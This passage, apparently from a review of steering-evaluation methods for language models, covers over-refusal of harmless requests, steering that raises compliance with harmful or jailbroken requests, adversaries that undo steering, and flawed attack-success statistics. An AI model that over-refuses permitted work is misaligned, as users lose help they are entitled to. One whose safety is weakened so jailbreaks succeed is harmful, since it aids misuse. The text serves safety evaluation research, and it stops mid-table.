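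The number of questions limits how small a loss a test can detect. With 200 questions and an accuracy of 80 per cent, the margin of error on a single score is about 5.5 percentage points either way. Using the same questions before and after helps, but if ten answers changed from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, the measured change of zero would still have a margin of about 4.4 points.

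### Ability lost to feature steering

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) found some of the largest losses. It tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that takes a description such as "be funny" and finds a set of internal features to adjust. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split a model's activations into many components, some of which people can interpret.

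The researchers combined 171 MMLU questions, three from each of the 57 subjects, with 14 requested behaviours. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B had to reason in writing before answering, so the steering had plenty of text to act on. GPT-4o mini rated the behaviour and the coherence of each response on five-point scales.

| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
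| 8B, no steering | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| 70B, no steering | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than the prompt did, but it lowered average accuracy by about 18 percentage points in the smaller model and about 12 in the larger one. Accuracy varied widely with the target behaviour. In the 8B model, it was 60.8 per cent when steering towards concise answers, 32.2 per cent for humour and 24.7 per cent for being educational and accessible, which is no better than guessing. Academic questions already elicit concise or technical answers, so those behaviours required little change.

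The accuracy figures measure both knowledge and the ability to give a usable response. A response without a properly marked answer counted as wrong, and most such responses were incoherent. Some of the lost points therefore come from models that may have known the answer but could not finish a usable response. This is still a loss to users, but counting missing answers separately would show how much knowledge the models had retained.

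Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting offers the best balance. But in the 70B model, the prompt raised the behaviour score by only 0.02, and an instruction with so little effect is unlikely to do much harm. It would be fairer to weaken the steering until its effect matched the prompt's. The study used only Auto Steer's default strength, and the researchers say a lower strength might have preserved more ability. They also tested only one steering method and one family of models, and did not check the judge's ratings against human ratings.

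*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had earlier reported a similar problem. Amplifying a feature linked to refusal lowered scores on standard benchmarks, but so did amplifying an unrelated feature linked to philosophy. This suggests that the steering method caused the damage, rather than the refusal it was meant to produce.

The damage also depends on the behaviour being steered. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares several methods in Llama 3.3 70B. One kept the MMLU score within about three points of the unsteered model's when steering towards either honesty or compassion. Another largely preserved the score for compassion but lowered it by 16 points for honesty. That method steers only when the activations fall on the wrong side of a boundary, and even neutral text fell on the wrong side of the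 honesty boundary, so the model received steering it didn't need. Together with the small changes found for other steering vectors, these results do not support a general claim that steering damages a model's abilities, so the damage has to be measured for each combination of method, behaviour and strength.

### Text that drifts off topic

Steered text can be fluent and show the intended property but have a quite different meaning from the original. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered the tense and aspect of verbs in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Tense places an event in time, while aspect distinguishes, for example, "she drives" from "she is driving". Changing a verb's tense should not alter the rest of the sentence, so unwanted changes are easy to notice.

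They used four main metrics:

- steering success, the share of outputs with the intended tense or aspect
- the degenerate rate, the share of outputs that lacked a verb or were too repetitive
- efficacy, the share that succeeded without being degenerate
- selectivity, the share that also kept the other verb property the same

When the models were asked to write any sentence, efficacy for tense was 94 per cent in Llama and 96 per cent in Qwen. Perplexity rose little in most cases. But steering Llama towards the present tense changed one output from a description of a sunset over the ocean to a sentence about a 25-year-old vegetarian. None of the four metrics reflected the change of subject.

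A new topic may not matter much when the prompt allows any sentence, but it matters more in another of their tasks, where the model had to repeat a sentence. Given "He has thought about this", Llama steered towards the past tense wrote "He had not thought about anything else", which has the right tense but a different meaning.

The researchers measured the drift with BERTScore, which compares two texts using a language model's internal representations of their words. Among successfully steered outputs, the average similarity to the unsteered text was 0.56 for free sentences, 0.69 for repetition and 0.77 for rewriting a sentence in another tense or aspect. Some of the difference comes from the change to the verb itself. Comparing each original sentence with a correct rewrite would measure that part, and any further drop in similarity would be a better estimate of the drift.

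## Measuring attack success and other safety effects

A steering vector that makes a model more agreeable may also make it more willing to help with a harmful request. The usual measure of this is the attack success rate. Take $n$ harmful requests $q_i$, collect up to $K$ responses $y_{it}$ to each, and let a judge $J$ return 1 if a response complies and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[J(q_i,y_{it})=1 \text{ for at least one } t \le K\right]$$

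Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that this measure is a share of requests, not of responses. A request counts as a success if at least one of its $K$ responses does. The attack may be just the plain request or a jailbreak, an input designed to get past a model's safety training.

### Three uses of the same name

Papers on steering use attack success rates for three purposes.

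| Purpose | What counts as a success | Out of | What a high rate means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring a side effect | The model complies with a harmful request | Harmful requests | The model is unsafe |
| Measuring steering against refusal | The model complies with a harmful request | Harmful requests | The steering worked |
| Measuring whether control survives | An adversary removes the steered behaviour | Behaviours that steering had produced | The control is fragile |

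*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) uses the rate at which a model complies with harmful requests to measure both the intended effect of steering and its side effects. For example, if steering a model to stop refusing raised the rate from 4 to 64 per cent, the rise would count as effective steering. If steering the same model to be less biased raised the rate from 4 to 10 per cent, the rise would count as harm.

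In a table that mixed these results, higher numbers would be better for some and worse for others. Even with some of the signs reversed, the adversary's results would not belong in the table, because they have a different denominator and may have nothing to do with harm. For example, an adversary who stops a model from using proper nouns has defeated the steering without making the model dangerous.

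### The number of attempts

If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attack attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$ = 0.10, the probability of at least one success in $K$ = 20 attempts is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 0.88. The same model therefore has an attack success rate of 10 per cent when measured over one attempt and about 88 per cent over 20.

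The calculation also assumes that every request has the same $p$. If one request in ten always succeeds and the other nine never do, the success rate for a single attempt is again 10 per cent, but the share of requests that succeed at least once in 20 attempts is also 10 per cent. Converting a single-attempt rate into a rate for many attempts therefore requires the results for each request.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, collected 49 responses from Llama 2 to each of 100 requests at each of 49 sampling settings. More random sampling mostly left the success rate for a single attempt at around 20 per cent, but raised the share of requests with at least one success. Many requests had moved from almost no chance of success to a small one, which hardly affects a single attempt but adds up over 49 attempts.

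According to the same paper, attack success rates can be compared if the underlying quantities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate is a sound estimate of its quantity (measurement validity). One published comparison fails the first condition. It reported success rates of 89 per cent for a new attack and 31 per cent for an older one, but the new attack had 392 responses per request to choose from, while the older one had a single response. Even with a 1 per cent chance of success per response, 392 independent attempts would produce at least one success 98 per cent of the time.

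A fair baseline for an attack is the unmodified request, repeated as many times as the attack is allowed. In Chouldechova and colleagues' test on Llama 2 7B, this baseline had a success rate of 83 per cent with 50 attempts. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study had a success rate of 88 per cent on the same model with about as many attempts, though with a different judge.

The number of responses an attack can collect per request can also reverse a ranking. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' comparisons, an attack that could collect up to 25 responses per request beat a single-response attack by 32 percentage points. When both could collect at most five, the first attack trailed by 50 points. The change also restricted how the first attack could search, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

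Attacks with adjustable settings raise a similar problem. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compares the success rate of an attack's best single setting with the share of prompts that at least one tested setting broke. The combined figure was 18 to 33 percentage points higher. A defender who wants to know which prompts are vulnerable needs the combined figure, but it grows with the number of settings tested and is comparable only with figures based on a similar number.

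### Judges and requests

A judge's false alarms matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose the true rate is 5 per cent and the judge catches 90 per cent of successes but wrongly flags 10 per cent of failures. The measured rate will be

$$0.90 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.95 = 0.045 + 0.095 = 0.14$$

Suppose a judge flags 90 per cent of harmful responses but also 10 per cent of harmless ones. If 5 per cent of attacks truly succeed, the measured success rate is 14 per cent, and about two thirds of the apparent successes are false. If steering then doubled the true rate to 10 per cent, the measured rate would rise only to 18 per cent. Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If the judge's errors were independent, a model that refused all 20 attempts would still have an 88 per cent chance of at least one flagged response.

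A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still give an unfair comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50 per cent, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the responses from each. The measured rates are 60 and 46 per cent, because the judge makes more false alarms on the first system and misses more successes on the second. The same can happen with the steered and unsteered versions of one model.

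Nguyen and colleagues applied three judges to eight attacks on three models. One attack had a success rate of 96.0 per cent by keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. It scored 62.7 per cent with a trained classifier and 2.7 per cent with an LLM judge that looked for specific and convincing answers. The attack ranked first of the eight with keyword matching and with the classifier, but last with the LLM judge. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 restated the request without refusing or answering it.

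The LLM judge was not always the strictest, since another attack scored 37.3 per cent with it and zero with the classifier. The study has no human labels for individual responses, so it can show that the judges disagree but not how often each is wrong.

Some of the requests are also poor tests of safety. One widely cited evaluation used 160 supposedly harmful requests and reported success rates of 31 to 52 per cent without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the set included a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. A model can answer that without breaking any reasonable policy, so a low success rate on such questions may mean only that the model refuses too much.

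### Harmful compliance as a side effect

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tests whether steering towards traits such as openness or self-awareness makes models easier to misuse. The researchers steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and gave them harmful requests, alone and with simple jailbreaks. On plain requests, steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With jailbreaks, some changes exceeded 30 points. Across all the tests, the largest increase was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50.

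The effect can be large. Steering Qwen2.5 14B towards self-awareness raised its compliance with plain harmful requests from 4 per cent to 42 per cent. Adding a jailbreak raised the rate to 80 per cent, but that figure should be compared with the unsteered model's rate under the same jailbreak, which is how the study calculates its changes.

A lower attack success rate is not always an improvement. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made the Qwen models less likely to comply with harmful requests but much more likely to refuse harmless ones. A model will also have a low rate if steering has made it incoherent. The study's judge labelled incomprehensible responses separately, and evaluations should report how many there are.

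The researchers then compared each steering vector with a direction in activation space associated with refusal. Under one jailbreak, their similarity explained 85 to 91 per cent of the variation in the vectors' safety effects in five of the six models, but only 2 per cent in the smallest. Similarity to the refusal direction is therefore a useful warning sign, but removing the shared component from the vectors reduced the average safety effect by only about 15 to 25 per cent in the five larger models.

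Vectors built for ordinary, useful purposes, such as making a model answer in JSON, can have the same side effect. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built such vectors from harmless data, and the vectors raised attack success rates to over 80 per cent on standard benchmarks.

### SteeringSafety

Harmful compliance is one of nine areas, called perspectives, that Siu and colleagues measure using 18 datasets:

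- refusal of harmful requests
- explicit bias, such as agreeing with toxic statements about a group
- implicit bias, such as relying on stereotypes to answer a question
- intrinsic hallucination, which conflicts with a text the model was given
- extrinsic hallucination, which has no support in the given text or the training data
- social behaviours, including sycophancy and attempts to prolong a conversation
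- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, which covers common misconceptions and distortion of a user's opinion
- normative judgement, which covers everyday morality and political views

They steer the first five and measure the effects on all nine. For a dataset $d$ with score $y_d$ before steering and $y_d'$ after it, effectiveness is the average share of the possible improvement that steering achieves on the target datasets $T$:

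$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{d\in T}\frac{y_d'-y_d}{1-y_d}$$

Entanglement measures the unintended changes on the other datasets, $O$:

$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{d\in O}(y_d'-y_d)^2}$$

Squaring gives large changes extra weight and hides their direction. If one of four datasets falls by 20 percentage points and the others stay the same, entanglement is 10 points. It is also 10 points if all four improve by 10.

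The researchers tested Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with five steering methods. DIM and ACE remove a direction from the activations, while CAA (Contrastive Activation Addition), PCA and LAT add one. For each combination of model, method and target, the researchers chose the layer and strength that did best on validation data, rejecting settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much.

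Steering against refusal worked best. DIM and ACE were more than 50 per cent effective in Llama and Qwen. Steering against bias never reached 20 per cent effectiveness, partly because the models already scored well. Results for hallucination varied widely between models. The benchmark does not test steering towards more refusal, which made models refuse everything in earlier work.

The table gives average entanglement in percentage points, leaving out political views, where neither direction is clearly better.

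| Area affected | Steering against refusal | Steering against hallucination | Steering against bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Normative judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Some effects were much larger than these averages. Scores for social behaviours fell by up to 76 per cent, and steering against refusal lowered scores for everyday morality by up to 26 per cent. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by as much as 25 per cent to the right in one model and 28 per cent to the left in another. Reasoning hardly changed, so testing only reasoning would have missed nearly all of these effects.

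Siu and colleagues also separated harmful changes from beneficial ones. Of 990 changes, 515 were harmful, 343 beneficial and the rest zero. The harmful changes tended to be larger and accounted for 84.3 per cent of the total squared change. When the target was refusal, however, only 30 per cent of the squared change in epistemic integrity was harmful.

The social results are the least certain, because the LLM judge agreed with people less closely on them (average kappa 0.71) than on refusal (0.92). The researchers describe the social results as indicative trends. They also limited free-text responses to 64 tokens, which may be too short to show whether a model that starts to comply goes on to give useful help.

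The small entanglement with refusal should also be interpreted cautiously. Siu and colleagues tested it with plain harmful requests, on which the unsteered models complied less than 5 per cent of the time. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found much larger effects when it added jailbreaks, so a model can look safe in this part of SteeringSafety even if steering has made it easier to attack.

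### Steering against over-refusal

Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, examined whether steering can reduce this over-refusal without weakening the refusals that should remain. They distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay the same.
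- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays the same, in this case refusal of harmful requests.
- Robust specificity means that the related behaviour also holds under a distribution shift, in this case when someone adds a jailbreak to a harmful request.

They tested five steering methods in four models of up to eight billion parameters. The methods explicitly accounted for refusals that should remain, in most cases by including examples of them in the training data. They also chose the steering strength that best separated harmless from harmful requests on validation data. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which, with every method, lost more safety under jailbreaks than the other three models. Safety here is one minus the harmfulness score from a model trained to detect harmful content.

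| Method | Compliance with harmless requests | Safety on harmful requests | Safety with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Trained vector (SSV) | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| Trained vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.30 |

With most methods, an evaluation using only ordinary harmful requests would have found greater helpfulness and little loss of safety. Yet safety with jailbreaks fell by 19 to 30 percentage points. The paper's text gives these losses as 35 to 55 per cent, which is relative to the starting score of 0.55. Safety with jailbreaks also fell with every method in the other three models, by 5 to 18 points. General abilities mostly held up, although SSV lowered Qwen's accuracy on MMLU by 29 points.

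Even partial orthogonalisation lost 25 points in Llama-3.1-8B. This method separates the direction for mistaken refusals from the one for justified refusals, so that removing the first should leave the second intact. Goyal and Daumé found a possible explanation in the activations, where harmful requests with jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. A vector that encourages compliance with harmless requests may therefore also encourage compliance with jailbroken harmful ones. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of high-dimensional data, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

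The jailbreaks came from an existing collection of prompts, and the researchers did not adapt them to the steered models. An attacker who did might cause larger losses.

### Control under an optimising adversary

An adversary may also want to undo the steering. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu et al., 2026) tests this with a new model, Mancelle-3B, which receives steering signals through a channel separate from its text. The paper compares this model with ordinary models steered with prompts, vectors or fine-tuning. The target concepts are mostly harmless, such as terms related to electrical circuits, and an LLM judge scores each concept's presence from 0 to 2.

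The adversary controls part of the input and tries to remove the concept from the model's reply while keeping the reply fluent. These attacks adapt to the target model, unlike the fixed templates in FaithSteer-BENCH's stress tests. In one test, an attacker model trained for 40 steps against each combination of model, steering method and concept. It received no reward when the target model's reply fell below a minimum fluency, so it could not succeed by making the model write nonsense. A different judge from the one used in training gave the final scores, which limits how much the attacker could gain by exploiting the training judge's mistakes.

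Castillo and colleagues count a concept as steered only if it scored at least 1 before the attack and fluency was at least 0.5. They count a steered concept as broken if the attack lowered its score by at least 0.5 and fluency by no more than 0.5. The table shows some of the results for 50 concepts.

| Model and steering method | Average score before | Average score after | Steered concepts | Broken concepts |
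|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, separate channel | 1.38 | 1.33 | 37 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt | 1.22 | 0.27 | 39 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, LoRA | 0.97 | 0.49 | 29 | 24 |
| Pythia-2.8B, mean-difference vector | 0.50 | 0.45 | 6 | 1 |
| Pythia-2.8B, prompt | 0.44 | 0.51 | 6 | 0 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned to follow steering prompts | 1.65 | 1.14 | 47 | 21 |

The mean-difference vector in Pythia shows why the restriction to steered concepts matters. It initially steered only 6 of the 50 concepts, so keeping 90 per cent of its average score is weak evidence of robustness. Prompting the same model kept 116 per cent, more than Mancelle, because there was almost no steering to remove. With only six concepts, even the corrected figures are imprecise. The steered concepts also differ between methods, so a method that succeeds only on easy concepts may face an easier test. Comparing methods on the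 concepts that all of them steered would avoid this, though few might remain.

Unsteered replies from these models scored almost 0.3 on average, so the prompted Qwen model's final score of 0.27 means that the attack removed essentially all the steering. Dividing 0.27 by 1.22 ignores this baseline and would wrongly suggest that 22 per cent of the steering survived.

A model can also keep a larger share of its score than another model and still end with a lower score. In another test, which searched for attacks in up to eight rounds, Mancelle kept 92 per cent of its score and the fine-tuned Pythia model kept 85 per cent, but Pythia's final score was higher, at 1.41 against 1.23.

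Mancelle's advantage depends on what the adversary can change. When an attack could optimise the numerical representation of the added input, Mancelle kept 81 per cent of its concept score. When the attack could also set other vectors that the model normally looks up for each token, the score fell from 1.33 to 0.38. Attacks directly on the activations weakened steering about as much in Mancelle as in the ordinary models.

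## Choosing the strength of the intervention and ruling out false successes

Researchers usually try a steering vector at many strengths and report the results for one. If they choose that strength using the test results, they can report control that does not exist. Each score reflects both the setting's true effect and chance, so the highest score probably overstates the true effect.

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tried 22 layers and five strengths for each behaviour, or 110 settings. If none of these had any effect and the model gave the target answer 60 per cent of the time, the best setting would still score about 77 per cent on average on 50 questions, assuming independent errors. The inflation would be smaller in practice because every setting is tested on the same questions, which makes the errors correlated.

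Hundia and colleagues chose settings on 50 validation questions and reported results on 50 others. Unsteered Llama 3.1 8B gave the sycophantic answer to 86 per cent of the test questions, and with two of the three methods for choosing a layer, the steered model still did so on 82 per cent. The gap is only two questions, so the steering vector may have had no effect.

Retuning the strength for each test condition also overstates control. Suppose a vector at strength 1 works on 60 per cent of ordinary prompts and 30 per cent of prompts with a role-playing preamble. At strength 2, it works on 50 and 45 per cent respectively. Taking the best strength for each condition gives 60 and 45 per cent, an apparent loss of 15 points, but a user who chose strength 1 because it worked best on ordinary prompts, and kept it, would lose 30 points.

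Researchers who train classifiers to work in new environments met this problem earlier. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) calls choosing a model on data from the test domain "oracle" selection. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) recounts that on Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits, most of the gains from specialised methods vanished once the test environment played no part in the choice of model. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) measures the possible leak of test data as the difference in test accuracy between oracle selection and selection on ordinary validation data. Steering studies could report the same difference.

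Recent steering papers vary in how well they guard against this. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) takes the best of several strengths for each rival method on each model and task. This favors the rivals, but some strengths that improved truthfulness lowered scores on another task, so a user with one fixed strength might not get both results. Yang and colleagues chose one strength per method using their English test prompts and acknowledge that this may inflate the English scores. Because they calculate retention by dividing the effect in other languages by the effect in English, inflated English scores would make retention look worse than it is.

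### Separate data, then no more changes

The remedy is to use different data for each decision.

1. Build the vector from one set of examples.
2. Choose the layer on a second set.
3. Choose the strength on a third set, along with tests of the abilities that steering must not damage.
4. Record the vector, layer, strength, prompt template and scoring rule, and stop changing them.
5. Run the test sets once and report the result, even if the intervention fails.

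If examples are scarce, researchers can use one validation set to choose both the layer and the strength, as long as they keep the test set separate. A researcher who adjusts the strength after a failed test has used the test set for validation and needs a new test set. If the test covers new kinds of input, none of those kinds should appear in the first three steps.

Repeated random splits can put the same questions in both the tuning and test sets. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tuned the intervention strength on half of their questions and tested on the other half, but they repeated the split with different random seeds and combined the choices. As a result, 18 to 22 of the 150 questions in each test half also appeared in the tuning half of another split. They disclose this overlap, which a single split would have prevented, but have not measured its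 effect.

Trying fewer settings also makes it less likely that one will come out best by chance. Hundia and colleagues ranked layers using only the activations used to build the steering vector. Their score, $d'$, is the distance between the average positive and negative examples along the steering direction, divided by the spread within each group. Searching only the three highest-ranked layers took 15 steered runs instead of 110 and recovered a median of 97 per cent of the full search's improvement. The shortcut worked least well for hallucination, where in Gemma-2-9B it reached 76 per cent on the test questions, compared with 96 per cent for the full search.

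For each intervention strength, Ding and colleagues calculate a fixed quantile of the control scores across several calibration datasets, then choose the strength with the highest value. When several strengths are nearly tied, they prefer one whose neighbours also score well, because an isolated peak is more likely to be due to chance.

That rule is based only on control, so it may select a strength that damages the model. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) suggests excluding strengths at which the output clearly degenerates, then choosing the one that makes the output express the concept most within a limit on lost quality. *LocUS* (2026) applies such a limit, or capability budget. On validation data, perplexity may at most double and the MMLU score must stay at or above 99 per cent of its original value. The perplexity limit is loose, because doubling perplexity adds 0.69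 to the average loss.

### Raj's capability budgets

Raj's study of Contrastive Activation Addition combined separate data, a strict budget and a final test. It covered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, short-sightedness about rewards, and coordination with other AI systems. Each behaviour had 204 to 900 question pairs for building the vector, and 68 to 300 each for validation and the final test.

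For each model and behaviour, Raj tried every layer at strengths −1 and 1, then searched nine neighbouring layers at nine strengths from −2 to 2. The chosen layer had the largest combined gain from steering towards the behaviour and away from it. Only then did the strength have to satisfy a budget on three protected benchmarks, which were MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). If $\Delta A_k(\alpha)$ is the change in accuracy on benchmark $k$ at strength $\alpha$, and LCB is the lower end of its 95 per cent confidence interval, the rule is

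$$\min_k \text{LCB}_{95}\left[\Delta A_k(\alpha)\right] \ge -\varepsilon$$

where the budget $\varepsilon$ is 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. For example, if MMLU accuracy fell by 0.5 points with an interval from −1.7 to 0.7, the strength would fail the 1-point budget and pass the 3-point one. It would also have to pass on the other two benchmarks. Among the strengths that passed, Raj took the one with the largest behavioural gain. Zero was always an option, so the procedure could decide against steering.

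Four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions give 56 cases at each budget. A frozen setting passed if the interval for its behavioural gain on the test questions was entirely above zero and all three benchmarks stayed within the same budget on new questions.

| Budget | Cases with nonzero strength | Survived | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
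| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The survival rates exclude cases in which the procedure selected no steering. Across all 56 cases, the 1-point budget produced a confirmed intervention in 16 per cent and the 3-point budget in 71 per cent.

At the strictest budget, 23 of the 24 nonzero settings kept their behavioural gain, but only nine met the capability requirement again. Across the study's 109 different nonzero settings, the probability of the target answer rose by an average of 0.125 on validation data and 0.124 on test data, so choosing the settings had inflated the gains very little. The detailed search covered 81 combinations of layer and strength for each model and behaviour, not many fewer than the 110 in Hundia and colleagues' study. But every validation set had more than 50 questions, and answer probabilities are usually less noisy than counts of answers, so luck probably affected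 the results less than in that study.

Raj chose the layer without considering the benchmarks. Another layer might have given a slightly smaller gain while reducing benchmark performance much less, so the survival rates do not show the best these vectors could do.

### Why a harmless intervention can fail

A confidence interval on an accuracy change depends on how many answers change, even if the changes cancel out. Score each question 1 if steering turned a wrong answer right, −1 if it turned a right answer wrong, and 0 otherwise. If a share $c$ of the answers changed, equally in both directions, the variance of these scores is $c$. The formula for paired differences from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, then gives a 95 per cent interval that extends on each side by

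$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{c}{n}}$$

With 1,500 questions and 6 per cent of answers changing, the half-width of the 95 per cent confidence interval is $1.96\sqrt{0.06/1500}$, or about 1.2 percentage points. An intervention with no measured net change in accuracy would have a lower bound of −1.2 points and fail a 1-point budget. To pass, it would need a measured improvement of about 0.24 points. A truly harmless intervention would show that much improvement by chance about 35 per cent of the time on one benchmark, but only about 4 per cent of the time on all three of a set of independent benchmarks of this size. With a 3-point budget, it would pass all three more than 99 per cent of the time.

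Chance may therefore account for much of the rise in survival between 1 and 3 points. A setting that met the 1-point budget during selection probably got lucky on the benchmarks and would need similar luck on the new questions to meet it again. Raj acknowledges that low survival at this budget may reflect uncertainty rather than real damage.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions an evaluation needs. For a harmless intervention to have an 80 per cent chance of meeting a budget of $\delta$ on one benchmark, it becomes

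$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,c}{\delta^2}$$

With $c$ = 0.06 and $\delta$ = 0.01, that is about 4,700 questions. An evaluator who cannot run that many should choose a wider budget before the test.

Behavioural test sets are often much smaller. Raj's test set for refusal has 91 questions. If the model refused about half of them, the 95 per cent interval on that proportion would extend about 10 percentage points either way. Raj reduces the uncertainty by comparing steered and unsteered answers to the same questions and by using answer probabilities instead of counts. In Miller's example, where the questions are evenly spread from hard to easy, using probabilities instead of one sampled answer per question reduces the variance of the average score by two thirds.

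The usual confidence intervals are also too narrow for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known success rates and found that nominal 95 per cent intervals from 100 questions contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, also gave intervals that were too narrow. If a steered model refuses all 20 harmful requests in a test, the usual formula gives 100 per cent with no uncertainty, whereas the Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 84 to 100 per cent. For the nine survivors out of 24 at Raj's 1-point budget, the Wilson interval runs from 21 to 57 per cent, and the true uncertainty is greater because many of the cases share a model and test questions.

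Ten replies to the same prompt, or the same question asked in five languages, are not independent pieces of evidence. Miller found that accounting for related questions could triple the standard error in real evaluations.

### Damage and transfer beyond the protected tests

Raj next tested the settings frozen at the 3-point budget on two tasks that the budget did not cover. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose by an average of 6.6 per cent, and rose more when the intervention was stronger relative to the size of the model's activations. Accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems fell by an average of 10.2 percentage points. As in Bhandari and Wade's study, the vector probably had more opportunity to cause errors in GSM8K's written reasoning than in tasks where the model only chose an answer.

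Of the 56 GSM8K intervals, 14 lay entirely below zero. If steering never had any effect, only one or two should have done so by chance. The other 42 included zero, but this is weak evidence that steering was harmless in those cases, because the test had just 64 questions. If steering changed a fifth of the answers, the interval would extend about 11 points either way, too far to distinguish a 10-point loss from none.

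Behavioural control also transferred unevenly between subjects. For sycophancy, Raj built separate vectors from questions about language research and questions about politics, then tested each vector on the other subject. The effect kept its intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, and its interval excluded zero in nine. Nine cases had a clear effect on the original subject, and the median share of that effect retained on the other subject was 46.5 per cent.

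Retention varied very widely around that median. One vector's effect reversed on the new subject (about −70 per cent retention), while another's grew to about 270 per cent of its original size. Both had small effects on the original subject, which makes the ratios unstable. The original sycophancy validation set also mixed the two subjects, so the new subject had some influence on the choice of layer and strength, though not on the vectors.

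The hallucination vectors transferred better. On 150 two-option questions from TruthfulQA, seven of eight cases moved clearly in the intended direction.

In free text, Raj used 24 prompts per behaviour and an LLM judge that scored the behaviour from 0 to 4 without knowing the model or the steering condition. These are the averages across the four models:

| Behaviour | Steered away | No steering | Steered towards |
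|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy responded as intended in both directions. Steering could reduce refusal but not increase it, and it raised the hallucination score in both directions. Raj did not check the judge against human ratings, so small differences may not be meaningful.

Some of Llama 3.1's replies had not ended after 4,096 tokens, on seven of 24 prompts when steering reduced refusal and on five of 24 when it increased hallucination. Raj excluded these prompts from the averages and reported them separately. A user would experience the unfinished replies as failures, so the averages make the results look somewhat better than they were.

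### What control directions can rule out

A steering vector may change behaviour simply because any large disturbance to the activations would. Researchers test for this by steering with other directions. Raj compared each of the 109 nonzero settings with 60 other directions, 20 of each of three types.

A random direction of the same length tests whether a push of that size is enough to produce the effect. To make a shuffled-label direction, the researcher swaps the positive and negative answers in a random half of the pairs and repeats the calculation. This keeps the examples and the procedure but removes the consistent contrast, so it tests whether the subject matter or format of the examples caused the effect. Pushes of equal length can disrupt a model to very different degrees, so for the last control Raj adjusted the strength of random directions until they changed the model's predictions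 on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did, measured by KL divergence.

The real vectors had an average effect of 0.124. The last column gives the number of settings at which the real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its controls.

| Control | Average effect, by model | Real vector clearly stronger |
|---|---|---|
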